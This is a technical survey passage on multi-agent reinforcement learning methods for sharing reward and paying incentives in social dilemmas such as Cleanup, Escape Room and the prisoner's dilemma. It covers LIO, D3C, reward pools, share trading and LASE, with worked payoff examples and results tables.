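This limit is 2.8 if everyone has an altruism of 0.5, 4 if the levels range from 0 to 0.5, and 7 if they range from 0 to 1. It is only an upper limit, so unequal altruism may do less damage than this. More importantly, each player in this model gives the same weight to every other player's cost. An agent in D3C or LToS may train on 0.3 of one partner's loss and 0.5 of another's, which no single $\alpha$ can describe. The theorems therefore don't establish whether learned, uneven shares are harmful or safe.

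These results also describe the worst game in each class. D3C's four-driver network is a linear congestion game, and its price of anarchy under selfish play was 1.23, far below the worst case of 2.5. D3C drivers came close to the optimum even though more altruism raises the worst case for the class. The objection is a good reason not to assume that more sharing always helps, but it is less reliable for predicting what a particular group of learning agents will do.

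Groups that contain both altruistic and selfish members are closer to the free-rider problem, and researchers have studied them in traffic where each driver has a negligible effect on congestion. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) notes that the inefficiency of selfish driving disappears if all drivers take account of their effect on total congestion. If only some of them do, congestion can be worse than if everyone were selfish. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) finds that when delays rise very steeply with traffic, even a very small fraction of selfish drivers is enough to make the worst case worse than under complete selfishness. Altruism cannot cause this harm on some simple road networks where delays rise linearly with traffic.

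The altruists in these models have caring weights, which leave the selfish drivers' incentives unchanged. With sharing weights, the selfish drivers would also bear part of the altruists' delays, and those that learn from their losses would have a reason to change their routes.

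## Adjusting shares to raise the agent's own return

D3C and LToS are both designed to help the group, but an agent that works for a single owner may do better by refusing to share. Suppose that in the four-player public goods game, three players divide their payoffs equally among all four, while the fourth keeps everything. Each sharer still gains by contributing, because a contribution raises the three sharers' combined payoff by 0.2. The fourth player would lose by contributing, so it keeps its unit and also collects a quarter of each sharer's payoff. It ends with 3.1, compared with 1.6 if all four had shared equally. The sharers end with 0.9 each, less than the 1.0 they would have had if nobody had contributed.

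An owner who can choose an agent's algorithm has good reason to choose one that refuses to share. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) similarly point out in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* that self-interested parties may not agree to train every agent on the group's reward. They instead let each agent decide what to give and train that decision on what the agent itself earns. An agent then gives only when giving changes its partners' behaviour enough to earn back what it gave.

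### Gifts as ordinary actions

The simplest way to do this is to add "give" to an agent's list of actions and let ordinary reinforcement learning decide when to use it. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) tried this with ten agents in Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents eat too many, as in HarvestPatch. Agents could fire a gifting beam, which split a reward of 1 among the agents in range, or a tagging beam, which removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. In one version the giver lost the reward it gave away. In two others it gave from a separate budget that it could not spend on itself.

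By the end of training, agents in all three versions had almost stopped giving. The groups in which gifts cost the giver avoided the long collapse in apples that the other groups went through, but Lupu and Precup attribute much of this to tagging. Early in training, agents often acted at random and sometimes lost reward by making accidental gifts. They learned to tag their neighbours so that nobody was in range to receive a gift, which later helped limit the number of agents eating. Lupu and Precup also see signs that gifts encouraged restraint for a while.

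They attribute the end of gifting to each agent's best response, which is to accept gifts and make none. Their agents also looked identical, so a giver could not avoid those that never gave anything back. Yang and colleagues add that the benefit of a gift is delayed. A gift reduces the giver's reward immediately, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after many learning updates, usually in later episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow in the same episode, so it counts the giver's loss but not a benefit that arrives in a later episode.

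### How LIO learns what to pay

Yang and colleagues' algorithm, LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), deals with the delay by calculating how a gift changes what the recipient learns. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a second neural network, the incentive function. This second network takes the agent's observation and the other agents' actions as input, and its output is a reward for each of them. Agent $j$ trains on

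$$r_j^{\text{total}} = r_j + \sum_{i \neq j} g_{ij}(o_i, a_{-i})$$

where $r_j$ is its reward from the game, $g_{ij}$ is the gift from agent $i$, $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes and $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all agents except $i$. Gifts are never negative, and the designer caps them. Unlike a sharing weight, a gift depends on what the recipient did and not on how much the giver earned.

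Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, making and receiving gifts.
2. Each recipient updates its policy parameters from $\theta_j$ to $\hat\theta_j = \theta_j + \beta f_j$, where $\beta$ is the learning rate and $f_j$ is the direction that increases its total reward, gifts included.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its own return from the game in the second episode, minus a charge for the gifts it made in the first.

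The giver's objective in step 4 is

$$\max_{\eta_i}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat r_{i,t}\Big] - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{j \neq i} g_{ij,t}$$

Here $\eta_i$ stands for the parameters of the incentive function, $\hat r_{i,t}$ for the giver's rewards from the game in the second episode, $\gamma$ for the discount on later rewards and $\alpha$ for the size of the charge. If $J_i$ is the first term, its gradient is

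$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \big(\nabla_{\eta_i} \hat\theta_j\big)^\top\, \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i$$

The first factor measures how the gifts changed the recipient's update, and the second measures how the recipient's new policy affects the giver's return. The giver computes the first factor by differentiating through the recipient's learning step.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma. Both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. A lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so a player that gives its partner slightly more than 1 for cooperating gains overall.

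Suppose the game lasts one round, the partner's policy is its probability of cooperating, and the partner's learning rate is 0.1. If the giver offers 0.1 more for cooperation, the partner's updated probability is 0.01 higher, and the giver's expected return rises by 0.02. The giver keeps raising its offer as long as the gain exceeds the charge. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents using exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation in this game.

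### What LIO agents learned

In the game Escape Room, an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door that opens only while enough other agents hold a lever. An agent loses 1 for any move that does not take it through the open door. The best possible total is 9 with two players, one of whom must pull the lever, and 8 with three players, two of whom must pull it.

Selfish learners either stayed put or rushed to the closed door, and their total return was negative. In tests with 20 training runs, LIO groups came close to the best total in both versions. Agents that could give reward as an ordinary action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. The LIO agent that ended up at the door rewarded the others for pulling the lever, while the lever-pullers learned not to reward the winner. Without gifts, the winner gets 10 and each lever-puller gets −1, so pulling the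 lever is better than staying put only if the lever-puller receives more than 1.

Yang and colleagues also trained pairs of agents in a small version of Cleanup, on maps of 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 squares, with five runs. One LIO agent cleaned the river while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they earned nearly as much as a pair that a central algorithm trained on the joint reward. Ordinary learners also learned to clean but then competed for the apples.

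Yang and colleagues tested which actions the apple-eater rewarded by pairing it with three scripted agents. One cleaned the river, one fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste, and one moved around in the river without cleaning. At several checkpoints up to 35,000 episodes, the apple-eater gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for misses. After 40,000 episodes, it rewarded misses too. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had forgotten the difference because its real partner no longer missed. A free-rider could exploit this by firing at nothing to collect rewards. The researchers add that agents can keep their rewards to others accurate by continuing to explore at random, but this may also disrupt cooperation.

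LIO agents can also exploit their partners. When Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent defected and gave its partner reward for cooperating. The LIO agent got about 0 from the game and its partner about −3, compared with −2 each under mutual defection. Their total rose from −4 to about −3, but all of the improvement went to the LIO agent. Only the gifts made cooperation worthwhile for the partner. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preventing such misuse is an open problem.

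### Objections to LIO

Gemp and colleagues object that LIO doesn't explain where the reward for the gifts comes from. The penalty in the giver's objective only discourages its incentive function from giving too much. The gifts are not subtracted from the reward used to train the giver's policy, so LIO is not budget-balanced. In Cleanup, a gift can be as large as 2 per step, twice the value of an apple, so an agent that eats apples can give away more than it earns. If the gifts came out of its own reward, it might find the division of labour less attractive.

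To compute the gradient, the giver must also know its partners' policies and how they learn. Yang and colleagues tested a decentralised method, in which each agent estimates its partners' policies from their actions and simulates their updates. Agents using this method solved both versions of Escape Room, but more slowly. The giver still has to know its partners' observations and rewards, and that they learn by reinforcement. Yang and colleagues argue that any agent needs this information to choose sensible incentives.

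Gemp and colleagues consider the method difficult to scale and decentralise. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, find that proposed solutions to social dilemmas often need global access to other agents' rewards or actions. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) addresses the case where agents observe only their own reward. LIO's designers chose the caps on gifts by hand so that a gift could outweigh the reward an agent loses by cooperating. If the game's rewards grew, the same caps might be too low. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) is about incentives in that situation.

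The Cleanup results are weaker evidence for LIO than the Escape Room results. Yang and colleagues' selfish learners fell well short of the best score on the small Cleanup map, but those that Gemp and colleagues trained in this game with the A2C algorithm did not. The original failure may therefore have come from the learning algorithm and not from the social dilemma. Gemp and colleagues didn't run LIO, because their agents have no access to one another's policies, so their comparison of LIO with D3C relies on Yang and colleagues' published curves. In Escape Room, selfish learners failed and LIO agents succeeded consistently.

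### Choosing how much to put in a pool

*Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (Tilbury and Radke, 2025) avoids the need to model partners' learning. Each agent has a behavioural policy that acts at every step of the game and a slower policy that, every 96 episodes, resets how the agent divides its reward. The slower policy sets the fractions that the agent keeps ($\psi_i$), pledges to its team ($\phi_i$) and pledges to the whole population ($\omega_i$), which sum to one. The gap between resets gives the other agents some time to respond before the slower policy learns whether a change raised the agent's return.

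Team pledges go into one pool and population pledges into another. Each pool pays its members in proportion to the fractions they pledged, so the agent trains on

$$R_i^{\text{cr}} = \psi_i R_i + \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_{j \in T} \phi_j} \sum_{j \in T} \phi_j R_j + \frac{\omega_i}{\sum_{j} \omega_j} \sum_{j} \omega_j R_j$$

where $R_i$ is its reward from the game and $T$ is its team. The slower policy learns by trial and error to increase the average of $R_i^{\text{cr}}$, which is the agent's own return after sharing. The pools pay out exactly what they take in, so the arrangement is budget-balanced.

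An agent that pledges nothing gets nothing from the pool, but this doesn't prevent all free-riding, because each agent's share depends on the fraction of its reward it pledges, not the amount. Suppose one agent earns 10 and pledges half, while its teammate earns nothing and pledges everything. The pool holds 5, and the teammate takes two thirds of it, or 3.33, without contributing anything. The first agent gets back 1.67 and ends with 6.67.

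If nobody changes its behaviour in the game, agent $i$'s gain from pledging a fraction $\phi_i$ is

$$\frac{\phi_i\,\Phi}{\phi_i + \Phi}\,\big(\bar r - r_i\big)$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\Phi$ is the sum of the other members' pledges and $\bar r$ is the average of their rewards, weighted by their pledges. An agent that earns less than this average gains most by pledging everything, and one that earns more does best by pledging nothing.

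In Cleanup, agents that eat apples earn the most, and agents that clean earn little or nothing. The pool can therefore reward a cleaner, but an idle agent with the same pledge receives the same amount. A free-rider that only eats apples would normally earn less by pledging, so it loses nothing by being excluded from the pool.

A high earner still has reason to pledge if its partner would otherwise stop cleaning. Suppose the agent that earned 10 would earn only 2 without its partner's cleaning. It is then better off pledging half, which leaves it with 6.67. The slower policy can learn this by trying different pledges, if the partner responds to them. In a larger group, however, each apple-eater would prefer that the others reward the cleaning.

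Tilbury and Radke tested six agents in Cleanup, in three teams of two. All six started by sharing all their reward with the whole population, then adjusted their shares as they trained. Over training, they earned 34.2% more reward than a group whose shares stayed fixed at that starting point. A group that always shared reward within teams earned slightly more than the agents that adjusted their shares, but divided it less equally.

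They then trained new agents with the first group's learned shares, now held fixed. These agents had the highest average reward of all, slightly above fixed team sharing, and a much more equal division of reward. The learned shares were therefore useful without further adjustment.

The agents started from full sharing, so the experiment shows that they could improve on a generous arrangement, but not that selfish agents would start sharing. All six agents also used the same method, so none was a committed free-rider.

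### Trading shares

Schmid, Kölle and Matheis, in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2022), let agents exchange shares in each other's future rewards. Their first test uses the same prisoner's dilemma as Yang and colleagues. If an agent holds a fraction $m$ of its partner's reward and has handed over a fraction $n$ of its own, cooperating costs it $1-n$ and earns it $2m$. It gains by cooperating when

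$$2m + n > 1$$

If the two agents swap equal shares, each must hold more than one third of the other's reward.

Rewards in this game are never positive, so an agent would refuse a share in its partner's reward even for free, which makes the first trade difficult. In their theoretical model, Schmid and colleagues introduce a broker that sets a negative price, so the seller pays the buyer to take the share. In their experiments, agents swap equal shares without a price, and only if both agree.

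They compared several arrangements in the prisoner's dilemma, where the best joint reward is −2, and in Cleanup with two or three agents:

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma, joint reward per round | Cleanup, two agents | Cleanup, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | −4 | Very low reward | Very low reward |
| Compulsory equal division | −2 | One cleans, one eats | Agents divide the work |
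| Choice to share or not in each round | −4 | – | – |
| Swapping shares by agreement | −2 | – | – |
| Setting shares before each episode | – | Joint reward of about 11 | Joint reward of about 7 |
| Voluntary common pool | – | – | Nobody learns to clean |
| LIO | – | One cleans, one eats | Nobody specialises in cleaning |

In the third arrangement, agents divide their rewards equally only in rounds when both choose to share. An agent can therefore defect and refuse to share in the same move, and both learned to do so. In the fourth, agents that have swapped shares keep them until both agree to swap back. An agent that defects after a swap still bears part of the harm to its partner, much as it would under a binding contract. This probably explains why trading worked when the free choice failed. Learning was slow, however, and the agents drifted towards defection first. When agents could trade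 in steps of 10%, they settled on keeping about 40% of their own reward and holding about 60% of their partner's.

Before each Cleanup episode, every agent proposed how much of its own reward to keep, and the highest proposal applied to everyone, so any agent could veto sharing. If two agents propose 40% and the third proposes 100%, all three keep everything. A free-rider then gets no share of the others' rewards, but the other two can't share with each other either. With three agents, the proposals never settled and looked more like a random walk, although one agent consistently learned to clean.

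In the voluntary pool, agents decide before each episode whether to join, and members divide their combined reward equally. If one of the three agents stays out, the other two can still share, but the outsider can eat the apples that grow after a member cleans. Schmid and colleagues designed this version to create a free-rider problem, and none of the agents learned to clean.

### When self-chosen payments are efficient

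Economists have studied the same question without learning agents. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, let players make binding offers before a game begins, such as a promise to pay another player if it cooperates. They find that the outcome is not always efficient, even when everyone has complete information and contracts cost nothing. Better learning alone therefore can't guarantee that agents that choose their own payments will do what is best for the group.

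One obstacle is that sharing reward to encourage cooperation can have its own free-rider problem, as it does in the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player that cooperates loses 1 and gives its partner 2, so the partner can cover the loss alone and still gain. In the four-player public goods game, a contributor loses 0.6 and gives each other player 0.4. A player that covered the full 0.6 would lose 0.2 overall. Two players could cover 0.3 each and gain 0.1 each, and the fourth player would get its 0.4 without giving up anything. But no player gains by offering a share if nobody else does.

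*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players who take turns making binding offers can reach a certain type of efficient outcome more often than players who make offers simultaneously, as in Jackson and Wilkie's model. Both that model and LIO assume that players always accept payments, though Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might refuse some.

### D3C driven by each agent's original loss

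Gemp and colleagues tested a self-interested variant of D3C in which each agent responds to its original loss instead of its mixed loss. The agent uses its shares to influence what its partners learn, as an LIO agent uses gifts.

Gemp and colleagues dropped the variant because it worked only with two players, and they don't explain why it failed in larger groups. One possibility is that an agent in a pair strongly influences what its only partner trains on, whereas in a group of ten each partner also receives shares from eight other agents. The agent's own shares would then affect its loss less, so it would have less reason to choose them well.

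LIO's failure with three agents in Cleanup fits this pattern, but group size doesn't fully explain it. Yang and colleagues report that LIO also works in a five-player Escape Room where three players must pull the lever. A winner earns 10 and each lever-puller needs an incentive of just over 1, so one winner can reward all three and still keep more than half. In the four-player public goods game, no player gains enough from another's contribution to provide the whole incentive for it.

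## Adjusting shares to how each partner behaves

An agent can also decide whom to share with by looking at what each partner has done for it. It gives part of its reward to partners that help it and nothing to those that don't. It does not have to estimate the group's inefficiency, as a D3C agent does, or predict whether it will earn back the reward it gives away, as an LIO agent does.

In the public goods game, players can gain by sharing only with those who contribute. When three players share equally with a free-rider who keeps everything, they end with 0.9 each and the free-rider ends with 3.1. If the three instead pass a quarter of their payoff only to each player who contributed, the free-rider ends with 2.2 and they end with 1.2 each. If the fourth player contributes, each of the three passes it 0.4, so it ends with 2.8 and they still have 1.2 each. The fourth player therefore does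 better by contributing, even though it never shares.

The best-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated two-player games. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Phan, Sommer and colleagues, in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that tit-for-tat works only if an agent can observe its partner's actions and tell which are cooperative. Moves in Cleanup aren't labelled as cooperative or not, so agents need another way to measure how helpful a partner has been.

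### Altruism that depends on the other player

LASE, the algorithm of Kong and colleagues, measures this helpfulness by its effect on the agent's own prospects. The name stands for "Learning to balance Altruism and Self-interest based on Empathy", and the idea comes from psychology. Kong and colleagues cite a brain-imaging experiment by Singer and colleagues (2006), in which volunteers watched other people experience pain. According to a summary in *Learning Empathy Through Virtual Reality*, men's empathic responses were much weaker when the person in pain had behaved unfairly, and a brain area related to reward became active instead. Women still responded with empathy to an unfair person they disliked.

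The experiment is more an inspiration for LASE than evidence for it. It shows that some people's empathy depends on how the other person has acted, but it doesn't show that groups cooperate better as a result.

Economists have built the same tendency into models of altruism. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, let a player's caring weight for an opponent depend on how altruistic the player believes the opponent to be. In his model, player $i$ gives player $j$'s income the weight

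$$\frac{a_i + \lambda a_j}{1+\lambda}$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two players' own levels of altruism, with negative values for spite, and $\lambda$ sets how much the other player's level matters. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a player with an altruism of 0.3 gives a weight of 0.4 to someone at 0.6 and no weight to someone at −0.6. It gives −0.1 to someone at −0.9, so it would make a small sacrifice to harm that person.

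Levine estimated the spread of altruism and spite in the population from bargaining experiments, and used the estimates to explain other results with reasonable success. But the estimates also imply that about 72% of people would give up more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and later economists have looked for models that avoid this conclusion.

LASE does not use negative weights. Its agents also judge their partners' actions, calculating a new weight for every partner at every step. Players in Levine's model instead respond to what they believe the other person is like, so a single unkind move matters only as evidence of the opponent's character.

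Other researchers have modelled empathy without any such condition. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) trained an agent that could eat food or pass it to a partner that could not get food itself. The agent rarely passed food when it could see its partner's energy level but was trained only on its own. It passed food regularly once its objective also included its partner's energy deficit, which always had half the weight of its own, whatever the partner did.

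Seeing a partner's need was therefore not enough to make the agent help. LASE also separates perception from generosity. Its agents try to work out what their partners see, but a formula determines their generosity by converting helpful actions into gifts. They never check whether their gifts increase their own return.

### How LASE sets a gift

LASE uses budget-balanced sharing. At each step, agent $i$ sets its sharing weight $w_{ij}$ for each partner $j$ as follows:

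1. A value network estimates how much reward the agent can expect from the game, given what it sees and what every agent has just done. The network learns only from the agent's own rewards, before any gifts.
2. A second network converts the agent's observation into a guess at what the partner sees.
3. A policy network uses this guess to predict how likely the partner was to choose each possible action.
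4. The agent calculates what it would have expected if the partner had acted as predicted. This is the average of the value network's estimates for all the partner's possible actions, weighted by their predicted probabilities, with everyone else's actions unchanged. It serves as the counterfactual baseline.
5. The agent subtracts the baseline from the estimate for the action that the partner really took, and scales the difference to get the sharing weight.

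The policy network in step 3 trains on the agent's own experience, so the prediction starts from what the agent would do in the partner's place if only the game's rewards mattered. The agent then fits the network in step 2 to make the predictions match the partner's real actions. A small penalty keeps the imagined view close to the agent's own, since the two agents share much of their surroundings.

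The full formula is

$$w_{ij} = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{Q_i(a) - \sum_{a'_j} \hat\pi_j(a'_j)\, Q_i(a_{-j}, a'_j)}{(N-1)\,\big(\max_{a'_j} Q_i(a_{-j}, a'_j) - \min_{a'_j} Q_i(a_{-j}, a'_j)\big)}\right)$$

where $Q_i$ is the value network's estimate, $a$ is the joint action, $a_{-j}$ is the part of it that agent $j$ does not control, $\hat\pi_j$ is the predicted policy of agent $j$ and $N$ is the number of agents.

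Suppose four agents play a simplified Cleanup in which a partner can clean, stand still or eat an apple. The agent expects a future reward of 10 if the partner cleans, 4 if it stands still and 2 if it eats. It predicts these actions with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the baseline is 4.5. If the partner cleans, its weight is (10 − 4.5) / (3 × 8), or about 0.23. If it stands still or eats, the result is negative, so the weight is 0.

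A negative result would mean that the agent should take reward from the partner. Kong and colleagues replace negative results with zero because collecting reward from an uncooperative partner is difficult. LASE agents can therefore stop giving reward to a partner but cannot take reward away.

The weight for one partner can never exceed $1/(N-1)$, so an agent cannot give away more than it earns. The weight reaches this limit only if the partner takes the best possible action when the agent was certain it would take the worst. Kong and colleagues compare this to the special pleasure of receiving help from someone you thought was unkind.

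The weights stay the same if every reward becomes ten times larger, because the formula divides by the gap between the partner's best and worst actions. LASE therefore needs no hand-set cap on gifts, unlike LIO. But the division also removes information about how much the partner helped. If the values in the example were 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02, the partner would get the same weight for cleaning, even though its choice would hardly affect the agent.

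The timing of gifts also matters, because each weight applies only to the reward that the agent earns in the same step. A partner that cleans while the agent eats an apple gets a share of that reward, but it gets nothing if the agent is walking at that moment. In Coins, a constant sharing weight makes Blue bear part of Red's loss when Blue takes a red coin. A LASE agent playing Red would usually bear the whole loss itself, because it would set Blue's weight to 0 in that step in response to the harm. Blue's main reason to leave the coin would then be the prospect of gifts.

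### The two-player case

Kong and colleagues analyse LASE in a two-player game where each player cooperates or defects. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets $T$, and the cooperator gets $S$. For the analysis, they assume that the networks have finished training and that the agent considers only the immediate payoff.

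Let $p$ be the probability with which the agent expects its partner to cooperate. If both cooperate, the partner's weight is

$$\frac{1 - \big(p \times 1 + (1-p)\,S\big)}{1 - S} = 1-p$$

If the partner defects, the formula gives $-p$, which LASE replaces with 0. The weights are the same whether the agent itself cooperates or defects, so an agent that exploits a cooperator has to give that partner a fraction $1-p$ of what the agent gained.

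This gift can make cooperation worthwhile. Kong and colleagues set $T$ to 1.2 and $S$ to −0.2 in their experiment. The table gives a player's payoff after gifts when each player expects the other to cooperate with the same probability.

| Expected probability of cooperation | Partner cooperates, player cooperates | Partner cooperates, player defects | Partner defects, player cooperates | Partner defects, player defects |
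|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.83 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.14 | −0.14 | 0 |
| No gifts | 1 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

At 0.50, cooperating earns more reward whatever the partner does, but at 0.95, defecting earns more, as it does without gifts. As cooperation becomes more predictable, it earns smaller gifts, until they no longer outweigh the extra reward from defecting.

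Learning should therefore settle between these extremes. Kong and colleagues derive a rule for how each agent's probability of cooperating changes during training, then simulate it on a computer. The exact resting point does not appear in their paper, but it follows from their rule if both agents start with the same probability, $\theta$, and predict each other correctly. The probability then changes in proportion to

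$$\theta\,(1-\theta T) + (1-\theta)\big(S + (1-\theta)\,T\big)$$

The first part is the advantage of cooperating over defecting when the partner cooperates, multiplied by the chance that it does. The second part is the same for a partner that defects. The terms in $\theta^2$ cancel, and the expression equals zero when

$$\theta^* = \frac{S+T}{S+2T-1}$$

For the payoffs in the experiment, this is 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

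The formula describes a stable mixture of cooperation and defection only when $T$ is greater than 1, so that a player is tempted to defect against a cooperator. In the games that Kong and colleagues consider, the resting point is then above one half whenever $S$ is above −1. This agrees with their simulations, in which LASE agents cooperated more than half of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. (In a snowdrift game, a player prefers to let its partner do the work but will do it alone if necessary.)

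Kong and colleagues also report that LASE always reaches full cooperation in stag hunts, where $T$ is less than 1 and $S$ is negative. Their rule implies this only if $S+T$ is positive. With $T$ at 0.5 and $S$ at −0.8, for example, two agents that both start with a probability of cooperating below 0.375 would end up defecting. LASE makes cooperation easier to reach in a stag hunt, but in the riskier versions agents must still start out likely enough to cooperate.

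In the experiment, two LASE agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma at a time and could see what both had done in the previous round. They learned to cooperate with a probability of about 0.93, higher than the formula's 0.83. Kong and colleagues describe the result as consistent with their theory, and both probabilities are well above one half. The theory leaves out the agents' memory of the previous round and any errors in their predictions, and either might explain the difference.

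### Results when every agent uses LASE

Kong and colleagues ran each experiment five times. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish learners ended up defecting. LASE and the opponent-shaping algorithm LOLA both reached a high joint reward, but LASE learned faster and more steadily. Agents that maximised the group's reward did best.

The four video games were Coins, Cleanup, a stag hunt and a snowdrift game. In the stag hunt, four agents can each catch a hare for a reward of 1, or two or more can catch a stag together and divide a reward of 10. An agent leaves the game after one catch. In the snowdrift game, clearing one of six snowdrifts gives every agent 6 but takes 4 from the agent that clears it. LASE groups came close to the maximum total reward in these two games, 20 for two stags and 120 for six cleared snowdrifts.

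In Coins and Cleanup, which were harder, selfish learners improved the group's reward very little, and LASE did better than every other method except training all agents on the group's total reward. In the stag hunt, LASE outperformed that method too. Agents trained on the group's total reward gain from later catches only while they remain in the game, so they tended to wait until the last few steps and miss the chance to hunt together.

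LASE also worked with larger groups. With eight agents on a bigger Cleanup map, it earned a total reward of 56.5, compared with 20.8 for inequity-averse agents, 1.3 for LIO and 0.1 for selfish learners. In an enlarged snowdrift game, it did only slightly better than inequity-averse agents, earning 232.6 compared with 227.8.

The comparison with LIO needs some caution. LIO earned only 20.3 in the enlarged snowdrift game, while selfish learners earned 135.0, which suggests that LIO's settings did not suit the game. Phan and colleagues found that LIO did much better than selfish learning in a similar version of Coins.

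To test whether predicting partners' actions helps, Kong and colleagues replaced the predictions with a uniform baseline, which treats all of a partner's actions as equally likely. Agents using this baseline learned slightly more slowly and earned slightly less, but they gave away more. The table also shows equality, which is 1 minus the Gini index of the agents' rewards and equals 1 when they all earn the same.

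| Game | Gift weight, LASE | Gift weight, uniform baseline | Equality, LASE | Equality, uniform baseline | Equality, maximising group reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 0.222 | 0.343 | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.785 |
| Cleanup | 0.346 | 0.457 | 0.802 | 0.685 | 0.496 |
| Snowdrift | 0.234 | 0.354 | 0.951 | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Stag hunt | 0.072 | 0.081 | 0.994 | 0.986 | 0.968 |

Kong and colleagues call the gift weights means, but 0.346 cannot be the average weight for a single partner in Cleanup because that weight cannot exceed one third. A formula in their appendix adds up the weights for every pair of agents. If the table uses the same formula, each of the four agents gave away about 9% of its reward with LASE and 11% with the uniform baseline.

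Kong and colleagues see the smaller gifts as a way to avoid giving away reward unnecessarily. With a uniform baseline, an agent keeps rewarding a partner for any action that is better than average, even if the partner was always going to take it. But larger gifts can also be useful. In the two-player game, a uniform baseline gives a cooperating partner a weight of one half, however reliable the partner becomes. With the payoffs from the experiment, that weight makes cooperating the better choice whatever the partner does, as in the first row of the payoff table. The uniform baseline should therefore produce full cooperation in that game, while accurate prediction produces less than full cooperation.

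The predictions also make the gift weights noisier. In Coins, the weight had a standard deviation of 0.186, almost as large as its mean. When Kong and colleagues let the agents see exactly what their partners saw, the standard deviation fell to 0.055 and the mean to 0.193. They suggest smoothing the weights over time, since relationships between people rarely change from moment to moment.

### Who does the cleaning

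In one of Kong and colleagues' Cleanup runs, one agent did all the cleaning and got no reward from the game, while the other three only ate apples. The cleaner received more gifts than any other agent, which narrowed the reward gap between it and the others. Kong and colleagues do not consider the three eaters free-riders, because the group needs both cleaning and eating to earn anything. This is reasonable as long as the eaters give gifts to the cleaner, since no agent would benefit if all four only cleaned.

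The equality score of 0.802 seems to include these gifts, because the score could be at most 0.75 if one of the four agents earned nothing. Agents that maximised the group's reward scored 0.496. In the example that Kong and colleagues show, two of these four agents earned everything, which would give a score of 0.5 if they earned equal amounts.

Agents that maximise the group's reward are indifferent to who receives it and cannot transfer it to each other. Someone who owned all the agents could let them earn the larger total and then divide it equally. LASE's more equal distribution matters more when the agents have different owners and nobody can redistribute the reward afterwards.

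Agents can also score high on equality when they all earn little. In Cleanup, selfish learners scored 0.824 for equality, slightly above LASE, and agents rewarded for influencing one another's actions scored 0.892, but both groups hardly increased their total reward. Kong and colleagues therefore warn against judging an algorithm by equality alone.

These results all come from groups in which every agent uses LASE, so they do not show how it treats a partner that never helps. (Kong and colleagues also tested LASE with selfish partners and with partners that followed fixed rules.)

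### Other ways to measure a partner's conduct

LASE agents need to observe their partners' actions, but not their rewards. Several other algorithms also let partners' conduct affect their rewards, but they use different information. Hostallero, Kim and colleagues introduced PED-DQN in *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations*. Phan and colleagues developed MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), and *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* describes DRIVE, a related method. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025) introduced LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward) in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

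| Algorithm | What an agent measures | What it needs from other agents |
|---|---|---|
| LASE | Whether a partner's action was better for it than expected | Their actions |
| PED-DQN | How good or bad the latest events were for it | Their evaluations |
| MATE | Whether its own situation has improved | Tokens |
| DRIVE | The gap between its average reward and a neighbour's latest reward | Their rewards |
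| LR2 | How much it earned with each neighbour, compared with its average | Their actions and ratings |

PED-DQN is for agents that have separate rewards but are willing to cooperate. In *Inducing cooperation by learning to reshape rewards in semi-cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning*, each agent sends the agents it observes its evaluation of what has just happened, and they use these evaluations to adjust their own rewards. This is closer to putting weight on another agent's reward than to giving reward away. It depends on the recipients' willingness to take the evaluations into account, and a free-rider could ignore them.

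After every step, a MATE agent checks whether its reward plus the future reward it now expects is at least as high as it expected before the step. If so, it sends each neighbour a token that adds a fixed amount $x$ to the neighbour's reward. Each neighbour then makes the same check, counting the token, and sends back $+x$ if it is doing at least as well as expected or $-x$ if it is doing worse. The first agent counts only the lowest reply, so a single $-x$ is enough to penalise it.

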